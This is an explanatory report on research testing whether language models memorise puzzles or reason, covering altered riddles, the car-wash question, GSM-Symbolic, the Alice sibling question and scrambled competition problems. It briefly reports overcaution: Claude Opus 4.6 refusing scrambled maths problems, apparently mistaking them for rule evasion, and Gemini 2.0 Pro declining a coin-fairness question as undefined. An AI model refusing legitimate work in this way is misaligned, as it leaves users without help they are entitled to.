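### Could the model take the edit for a typing error?

Someone who reads that the cowboy left on Monday may assume the writer made a mistake, because "How is this possible?" is a strange question to ask about a story with nothing puzzling in it. Chatbots often receive misspelled and garbled questions, and answering the question the user meant to ask is usually helpful. So a model that answers "the horse" may have detected the edit and corrected it. It would still need to have memorised the original, but the error would be a misjudgement of the user's intention rather than a failure to reason.

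In one puzzle from *Phantom Recall*, models gave the usual answer even though a change in wording had made it wrong. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One of them wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The variant's wording is so odd that this correction is understandable.

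Yan and colleagues tested the objection on RoR-Bench by putting a statement before each problem that guaranteed the wording was correct and told the model to follow its literal meaning. If models had mainly been correcting supposed typing errors, this should have removed most of the gap between their scores on the original and altered problems. With the statement, scores on the altered problems were still 46.9 points lower on average, compared with 52.0 points without it.

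The statement raised o1's score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0% and GPT-4.5's from 26.6% to 37.2%, but R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. Even these gains may not all come from ruling out typing errors, because an instruction to read literally could also make a model more careful. On the other hand, a model might ignore the statement. While setting up the automatic grading, the researchers found that GPT-4o, the grader, kept questioning the altered problems even though it had the correct answers, and stopped only when they firmly told it not to.

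Literal reading also led to errors on the original problems. With the guarantee in place, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on them fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. When asked whether a coin game was fair, the model replied that the problem did not define fairness and could not be answered.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a related approach, using a prompt that told the model not to rely on memorised solutions or unstated assumptions and to reread the question before finishing. Five open models gained between 5 and 10 points on the variants. As with RoR-Bench, stricter instructions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but most of the errors remained.

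The retold unpuzzles do not answer the objection. A story about football fans has no famous wording to restore, so the retelling would help both a model that corrects supposed typing errors and one that recalls answers. The improvement shows that resemblance to the original causes errors, but not whether the model overlooked the edit or deliberately undid it.

Fascendini and colleagues did not test whether models treated the edits as typing errors either, but some of their edits are too extensive to look like mistakes. One riddle describes something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish, and the answer is a map. In the altered version, it has all six, and the answer is the Earth. Comparing models' wrong answers on such heavily edited puzzles with those on one-word edits would show how much the objection matters.

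o1 failed the boat problem when the boat was "drifting" and again when it was "floating", but it detected the difference when the problem used both words. This result fits both the typing-error explanation and the view that o1 had missed the edit, because two words with the same meaning are unlikely to be a mistake and are also harder to overlook. A model's written reasoning can sometimes show which explanation is right, because any mention of a suspected misprint means the model detected the change. The most useful reply would answer the question as written and add that it resembles a well-known puzzle with a different answer.

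### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a follow-up by the software company Opper, only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated tries.

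The question has no famous original with the answer "walk", though it looks like an altered riddle, so the models' error can't come from a stored answer to a particular puzzle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Says Walk* that the short distance was enough to cause the error.

They asked seven open models about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with the same question about a coffee shop. For coffee, people can sensibly walk when the shop is near and drive when it is far. For the car wash, the distance should make no difference. The researchers measured each model's preference as

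$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. A model that reliably took account of the car would have a negative score at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here *d* is the distance, and δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The purpose of the trip did affect the answer, but in six of the seven models its effect was too weak to outweigh a short distance. These models switched to driving only when the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

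The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance because it had little preference for walking to begin with, not because it treated the two errands in fundamentally different ways. At 10 metres its score for coffee was only 0.9, and a shift of −2.5 lowers that to about −1.6, which makes "drive" roughly five times as probable as "walk".

"It's close, so walk" is good advice for most short trips, and models have presumably learned it from many texts. Applying it to a trip to a car wash is close to template recall, but no memorised puzzle is involved. A wrong answer to an easy question is therefore not enough to show that a model is recalling an original puzzle, which is why it matters whether the wrong answer to an altered riddle matches the original's solution.

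The models generally had the information that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In Jo's small study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 tries. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of them, although that question gives the answer away. The model answered correctly in only 6 of 20 tries when it was told in advance that the car was parked in the driveway, and in 17 of 20 when it had to state the situation and the task before answering.

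The improvement depended on what else was in the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 tries when given the same instructions alone, but in at most 6 of 20 when those instructions were inside a longer prompt from a commercial product.

Newer models also fail on questions of this kind. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models on 1,145 requests that contain distracting numbers and an impossible step, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of the requests and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the models stayed below 30%. The researchers kept requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Models that failed could often supply the relevant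 fact when asked about it without the surrounding task.

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without considering where the car is. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, in each version.

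| Solver | Requirement applies (should be high) | Requirement removed (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it sometimes applied a requirement that the puzzle no longer contained. The human figures are slightly inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

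Scores on altered riddles also mean little without scores on the originals, because a model that took every riddle literally would do well on the altered versions and badly on the originals. The car-wash question has become famous, so a newer model could recall the answer "drive". The gift-card version would then be an altered puzzle whose usual answer is wrong.

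## Do irrelevant clauses and changed numbers reveal a lack of reasoning?

Changing the numbers in a school maths problem usually lowers a model's score by a few points, and harder sums or chance may explain much of that drop. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered the scores of leading 2024 models by 15 to 32 points, but some of the clauses researchers called irrelevant look relevant to a careful reader. The strongest evidence of faulty reasoning comes from a short question about a girl named Alice and her brothers and sisters.

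### A hundred problems turned into templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, tested 25 models on reworked problems from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GSM8K is so popular that there is a serious risk its problems are in the models' training data.

The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks. They set rules for filling the blanks, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They then filled each template 50 times, which gave 50 versions of the 100-question test and 5,000 problems in total. In one of the original problems, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14, and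 every variant of this problem can be solved with the same steps.

Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, scored 88.0% on the original questions and an average of 82.1% on the variants. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also varied across the 50 versions of the test, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. When the researchers changed only the names, scores stayed closer to the original results.

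Phi-3.5-mini solved 82% of the variants even though their answers were new, so memorised answers can account for only a small part of its score on the originals. It is harder to rule out that the model recalled a memorised solution template, because the same method solves all 50 variants.

### Sampling error and bigger numbers

A score on 100 questions is uncertain even if nothing is wrong with the questions. Suppose a model has an 88% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind. On different sets of 100 such problems its score will typically deviate from 88% by

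$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. About 95% of its scores will fall within two such deviations, between roughly 82% and 94%. This variation is called sampling error, and Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the variants is just inside the range.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique in ICLR Blogposts, applied statistical tests to Apple's figures. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals, and one did significantly better. "Significantly" means that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time. Joint tests on seven models at a time gave weak evidence of an overall decline.

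The critique also points out that the variants may involve harder sums. In the toy problem, the template allows 85 to 200 bouncy balls and 100 to 500 toys in total, so it can't produce the original problem, which has 14 balls and 62 toys. Using a separate test of addition, the critique estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

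Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models calculate well with numbers of this size. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, wrote in its solutions, and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma lost.

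Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver that understands a problem should get it right every time, whatever names it contains. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed problem after solving the original. These failures justify criticism of the model's reliability, but they don't suggest that it was recalling memorised answers, because the original answer would still have been right.

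### A separate baseline for every problem

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method whose formula is

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id})$$

In this formula, the chance of a correct answer depends on whether the question is a variant and on which of the 100 problems it belongs to. "Id" is the problem's number, and the term in brackets gives each problem its own baseline difficulty. The method is called "mixed" because it combines these separate baselines with one effect shared by all problems.

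The baselines are needed because a model that gets one variant of a hard problem wrong tends to get the other 49 wrong too. Five thousand such answers contain much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions, and an analysis that ignored this would find significant differences too often. To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula. They did this 2,000 times for each model.

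Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. But 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average when there are no real differences. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's Phi-2 showed a significant loss, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

A loss can be real even if it is not statistically significant. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average loss was 5.3 points. But all the models answered the same questions, so anything that made these variants harder would have lowered all the scores together.

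The rerun also casts doubt on two of the four significant differences in Apple's figures. Apple reported that Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6% and that Llama 3 8B rose from 61.0% to 74.6%. In the rerun, Gemma 7B barely changed, going from 48.0% to 47.7%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. In Apple's table, each of these models has exactly the same score on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, so someone may have entered the same figure twice.

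### Controlling for the size of the numbers

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They then gave every question a score for its numerical load, the sum of the logarithms of the whole numbers in it:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.1. A variant with 80, 50, 60 and 300 would score 7.9. Adding γ to the formula shows whether variants are still harder than originals with the same numerical load.

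The table gives the results as odds ratios for the eight models that had shown a significant loss. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. At 0.5, a model that solves the original problem half the time solves the changed version a third of the time.

| Model | Variant effect | After controlling for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
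| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-trained) | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-trained) | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Controlling for number size removed significance in half of the models, but this overstates its effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, number size does seem to explain a good part of the loss. For Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, the estimates barely changed. Both had only just passed the 5% threshold, so a slightly weaker or less certain estimate was enough to make their results non-significant. After correction for multiple tests, Phi-2 is again the only model with a significant result.

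Phi-2 seems to struggle mainly with calculation. When it wrote a short program to compute the answer, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, the loss appeared only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for these two was that the models were repeating patterns from training. That leaves only a few of the 20 models, all of them small and now old. The rerun did not include GPT-4o, which had lost almost nothing on changed numbers.

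### Five small kiwis

Apple's better-known result comes from a second set of problems, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

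The losses were far larger than those from changed numbers (all figures in per cent):

| Model | 100 originals | Changed names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

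Sampling error cannot explain such large drops in accuracy. The critique in ICLR Blogposts found that all 25 models did significantly worse with the added clause, and described these as the study's most interesting results. Harder arithmetic doesn't explain the drops either, because the clause requires no calculation.

Worked examples did not reliably help. The researchers put eight solved variants of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, before the question, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Some of the weaker models improved a lot, but others did not improve.

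Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. They noticed, for instance, that models tended to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication, which is an example of what this report calls template recall. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a model trained on many such problems may have learned to use every number it is given.

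### How irrelevant is an irrelevant clause?

People normally mention a detail because it matters, so a model may have some reason to use one that seems irrelevant. Another of Apple's problems asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. The word "if" presents the donation as a condition of the question, and a person might well wonder whether to take it into account. The kiwi problem is a fairer test, because the size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count.

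In March 2026 a blogger repeated Apple's NoOp test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the problems, so the blogger had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 variants. Of these, 945 were usable, and on the full set the models lost about as much accuracy as in Apple's study.

GPT-5.5 then judged which of the clauses were irrelevant, and approved only 117 of them, or 12%. It approved a bulk discount for orders of 50 or more in a problem about a smaller order. It rejected a clause in which three of a basketball player's three-point shots were later ruled two-pointers, which would change his total. On the 117 approved problems, the models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

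GPT-4o's result matters most here because the blogger used the version that was current when Apple's study came out. Later training therefore cannot explain why it coped with the irrelevant clauses. The blogger's test differed from Apple's in its choice of clauses.

However, the rerun has weaknesses. Nobody outside Apple can check whether the original clauses were as ambiguous as the new ones. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 36% of the clauses, while the first passed 12%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the losses were indistinguishable from zero whichever judge selected the clauses. With 117 problems, the rerun can't rule out a loss of 3 or 4 points, though it would reveal one of 30.

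Both judges are also language models, which risks circularity. If models all tend to treat stray numbers as important, the judge will tend to throw out the clauses that mislead the models under test. Human judges would be a better check. The blogger's result shows that models can ignore a clause when it is plainly irrelevant, but it doesn't show that every clause they failed to ignore was ambiguous.

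*Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports the view that the content of distracting text matters more than its presence. As the distracting text became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote longer solutions and got fewer of them right. Longer distracting text did not lengthen their solutions.

### Where the wrong step enters

Qu and Gomes (2026) made a stricter comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They rebuilt the NoOp test for Llama 3.3 70B and paired each problem with a matched version of the same length. The matched version's extra clause contained the same numbers but used them in a neutral description. In 346 pairs, the model solved the matched version and failed the problem with the distracting clause. Neither the extra length nor the extra numbers can explain those failures.

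To find where the model went wrong, Qu and Gomes copied its internal activity for the text of the twin into the failing run, one layer at a time. The model's 80 layers process the text in sequence. Copying at any layer up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other tests on ordinary problems suggest that the model selects its operations between these layers and connects them with the numbers only at layer 40. So the clause seems to disrupt the choice of what to add or subtract, rather than the calculation.

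They also identified 134 components in these layers that worked against the wrong step. When the output of these components was doubled, the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously failed. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen components in other layers fixed 19%, so part of the gain comes simply from disturbing the model.

Template recall would produce a fault in planning, but such a fault does not show that the model lacks a method. Qu and Gomes argue that models do solve word problems in an orderly series of stages, and that the distracting clause disrupts one of them. The location of the fault also cannot settle the dispute about ambiguity, because a model that had good reason to think the clause mattered would change its plan in the same layers. The researchers chose each clause by hand so that it did not affect the answer, but they checked only a sample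 of the finished problems.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, avoided both long sums and extra clauses. Their question gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. If she has *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They tested four versions:

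| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 answered version 4 correctly almost every time and version 3 almost never, in 60 tries at each. Sampling error is at most about 6.5 points, so chance cannot cause a gap this large. Averaged over the four versions and three prompt styles, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most other models scored below 20%, and some never gave a right answer.

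The study's control questions, its best feature, keep the story but ask how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models got nearly all of these right in every version, including models that had failed the main question completely. The question about girls has the same answer as the main one, *M* + 1. The models could therefore do the addition and identify Alice as a girl, but often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

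Ambiguity does not explain the errors well. Readers have to assume that the children share both parents, but the same is true of the controls. Nezhurina and colleagues also added the sentence "Alice is female", which gives no new information because the question already refers to her as "she". Average scores rose, so some errors probably came from overlooking Alice, but scores still varied widely between versions. With the added sentence, GPT-4o was right nearly every time on versions 2 and 4 and far less often on versions 1 and 3.

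The answers to the two versions that GPT-4o solved are 3 and 2, while the answers to the two it often failed are 5 and 7. Small numbers are more common in text, so the tendency towards common answers that McCoy and colleagues found may have contributed, though four versions are too few to confirm this. Word order does not explain the pattern, because each pair includes one version that mentions the brothers first and one that mentions the sisters first. The question about girls has the same four answers but caused no swings, perhaps because models were more confident in their working there.

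*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), the journal version of the study, also covers early reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. These did clearly better than ordinary models, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between equally difficult versions of the question. The question has been public since June 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it, and "add one for Alice" is an easy template to learn.

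Nezhurina and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot reason at all. When the better models answered correctly, their written working was usually correct too. The swings in accuracy suggest a method that works in some cases and fails in others for no good reason.

### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed only how problems were written, keeping their numbers and meaning the same. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and altered them in 13 ways. Some alterations replaced words with others and gave the definitions. Others reversed the letters in every word, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text into a grid in a zigzag. The prompt supplied any rule a model needed to recover the text.

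GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while the open models lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, and the refusals don't show whether it could have solved the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules.

Golikov and colleagues describe the open models' losses as fragile reasoning, but a model must read a problem before it can reason about it. Its chance of success is roughly

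$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{text recovered}) \times P(\text{solved} \mid \text{text recovered})$$

and a low score can come from either factor. Most of the evidence points to reading. All the models coped fairly well with replaced words. The damage came from alterations that split words into single characters, which also break up the tokens that models are used to. Two open models then fell to zero on some tasks. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the grid, but 65% when it ran up and down, though the mathematics was identical.

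A simple control would be to ask the models only to write out the unscrambled text. If they could do that and still failed the problem, the failure would come from the reasoning or from having to unscramble and reason at once. The length limit also matters, because the researchers counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong. On one task, Nemotron 7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

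High scores may also reflect memorisation, because the competition problems and their answers are public. A model that recognised a problem from a few fragments could recall the answer without unscrambling the rest.

In a further experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the reading difficulty. They gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems came before it. This is a weakness in keeping track of a long task, and it would affect familiar and unfamiliar problems alike.

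### Which drops survive?

The table sets each kind of loss against ambiguity, arithmetic and chance.

| Loss | Could ambiguity explain it? | Could harder sums explain it? | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | No | In part | For most single models, yes |
| Irrelevant clause | Largely, if the 2026 rerun is right | No | No |
| Alice's brother | No | No | No |
| Scrambled text | No, but difficulty in reading could | No | Not the large losses |

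Only the swings in accuracy on the Alice question clearly remain after all three controls, and the study measured them on models that are now one to three years old. The losses from irrelevant clauses may partly remain, since subtracting the small kiwis is hard to defend as a reasonable reading of the question. To find out how much, someone would have to collect clauses that people agree are irrelevant and test them on current models.

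The failures that remain suggest that a model's choice of method can depend on details that should not affect it. They do not show that models have no method of their own.

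## Which measurements separate memorised from generalised performance?

No single measurement reliably separates memorised from generalised performance. The best evidence combines tests of whether a model still solves a question after an edit, whether it solves the edited version when phrased in unfamiliar words, and whether it can recite the original. Results are clearest when researchers control a model's training data, because they know which questions the data contains.

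### Scoring inconsistency

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured how often models solve a logic puzzle but fail a slightly edited version of it. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one too. The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Jacob's statement is changed to "Oliver is a knight", both must be knaves.

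A program generates puzzles with two to eight people, makes small edits of this kind that change the answer, and computes the new solutions. It is meant to reject edits that allow more than one solution, which are easy to make by accident. The paper's own illustration contains such an edit. Jacob's new statement is that Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knight, so Jacob could be either a knight or a knave.

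The researchers' score, LiMem, combines accuracy on the originals with consistency, the share of solved originals whose variants the model also solves:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.60 would solve 80 out of 100 original puzzles, and would also solve the variants of 48 of those. It would solve the other 32 only in their original form, so its score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.32.

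A low memorisation score is ambiguous, because a model that solves almost no problems also scores close to zero. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

High scores can mislead as well. Suppose a model has memorised nothing but makes random slips, so that it solves any puzzle, original or variant, with probability *p*. Its expected score is

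$$p \times (1 - p)$$

which is 0.16 for an accuracy of 0.80 and at most 0.25. Half of the 0.32 in the example could therefore come from ordinary unreliability. Asking the original questions a second time would show how much does, because an unreliable model would also fail some of those.

In the paper's first version, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a memorisation score above 0.3 on three-person puzzles, which the researchers took as a sign of memorisation. But the program had only just generated these puzzles, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. The model solved about 63% of them, and at that accuracy random slips alone would give a score of about 0.23. The rest of the score may come from a method that works for some combinations of statements but not others.

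### Memorising and generalising at once

To be sure what a model had seen, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained on chosen material) Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. In one setup, the training material contained only questions and answers, with no working.

GPT-4o mini eventually solved nearly all of its three-person and five-person training puzzles. Both models generally had higher LiMem scores on training puzzles than on new ones, and the scores reached about 0.5 for eight-person training puzzles. Random slips could produce at most half that score, so the models had clearly memorised many of the answers.

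The models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. GPT-4o mini, trained only on the answers to five-person puzzles, improved by 26 percentage points on new eight-person puzzles and by 25 points on new two-person ones. Memorised answers cannot explain this, because the new puzzles have a different number of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, it solved about 90% of new four-person and five-person puzzles.

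As training went on, Llama's LiMem score on its training puzzles rose, but it failed edited versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it solved. Both can happen because LiMem also depends on accuracy. In an invented example, a model that solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails the edited versions of 80% of those scores 0.32. If it later solves all its training puzzles and fails half of the edited versions, its score rises to 0.50, even though it now solves 50 edited versions out of 100 instead of 8. Someone who looked only at the score would think the model had become worse at reasoning.

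Further checks also suggest that the models had learned something general. Training still helped when up to half of the answers in the training material were wrong. A simple classifier using only the fine-tuned Llama's internal activity could distinguish true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, much better than it could using the model's activity before fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues found a similar mixture of memorisation and generalisation with a different kind of logic puzzle.

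The score depends heavily on the type of edit. Changing what a character says raised it more than rewording the puzzle did. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights always lie, the models solved almost none of the puzzles and Llama's score was about 0.8. These results may have little to do with memorised puzzles, because "knight" suggests an honest person in ordinary text too.

### One changed number, one paraphrase

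Two different edits to the same question can show which kind of memory a model relies on. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three open models from DeepSeek on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. They first had each model answer without written reasoning and kept only the problems it solved at least once in ten tries, because it might have either recalled those answers or worked them out internally.

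They then changed one number in each problem so that the old answer should no longer be right, and counted how often the model still gave it. In a separate version, they paraphrased and reordered the text without changing the answer, and counted how often the model was still right. The table shows some results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, again without written reasoning.

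| Language | Still gives the old answer after a changed number | Right after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 81% |
| German | 31% | 86% |
| Chinese | 28% | 91% |
| Japanese | 47% | 85% |
| Swahili | 37% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but recomputed most. The figures in the first column are upper limits on recall, because about 10% of the number changes accidentally left the answer the same. A miscalculation can also happen to give the old answer, especially over ten tries.

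The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. As with other inert edits, a high score doesn't rule out answer recall. A drop doesn't prove it either, because of how the researchers chose the problems. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A problem that the model solves only 65% of the time could easily get into the selection by luck. In another ten tries, the model would fail it 35% of the time on average, even with the same wording. A second run with the original wording would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the paraphrase.

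In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) took 750 programming questions that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one keyword in each with a synonym. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, which they attribute to memorisation. But the 100% is a result of the selection, and they report no second run of the unchanged questions, so some of the loss might have occurred without the synonyms. Accuracy was also similar whether the synonym was more common than the original word (95%) or less common (92%).

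Number changes also can't detect template recall, because the usual method still works, as it did on Apple's reworked maths problems.

### Original, variant and retelling

A model may fail a variant because it recalls the original or because it can't do the task. Retelling the variant in unfamiliar words helps to show which, as Malek and colleagues did when they turned chameleons into football fans. When the edit changes the answer, the full design has three questions: the original, the variant and the retold variant. The table shows what each pattern of right and wrong answers suggests.

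| Original | Variant | Retold variant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model has a method that works, or has seen all three |
| Right | Wrong | Right | It recalls the original, or takes the edit for a mistake and undoes it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the skill that the variant needs, and may have recalled the original |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The new wording causes difficulty, or the model has memorised the variant |
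| Wrong | Right | Right | The original is harder, for example because it contains a trick |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The familiar wording leads it to a method that doesn't fit |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Chance, or a memorised variant |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It can't do the task, which reveals nothing about recall |

The second row is the best evidence of recall, particularly if the model gives the original's answer to the variant. But one question is never enough evidence, because random errors can produce every pattern in the table. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version will produce right–wrong–right in 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12.8% of cases, or about 26 questions in 200.

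If slips were the only cause of errors, right–right–wrong would be as common as right–wrong–right, so it is useful to compare the two. If 60 questions out of 200 show right–wrong–right and only 26 show right–right–wrong, there are 34 more right–wrong–right results than slips alone would produce. Similarity to the original would be a plausible cause of the excess.

The retelling must be as difficult as the variant. If a story about football fans is clearer than one about chameleons, the model may do better on it for reasons unrelated to memory. Retelling the original question in the same way provides a check, because it shows how the new wording affects performance when the logic has not changed.

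### Disguised puzzles

Some tests consist entirely of reworded versions of existing puzzles. *Mystery-Zebra*, from *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025), rewords two famous grid puzzles that appear all over the internet, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with such things as houses and pets. Beyer and Reed disguised the words but kept the logic the same, and models did drastically worse. They also wrote new grid puzzles, on which performance depended mainly on the number of items. New puzzles of the same size are a useful second comparison, because if the disguise only stops a model from recalling the famous puzzle, the model should do about as well on the disguised version as on a new one.

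In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the questions more thoroughly. They took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. They swapped letters of the language throughout each problem, so the words became unrecognisable but still followed the same rules.

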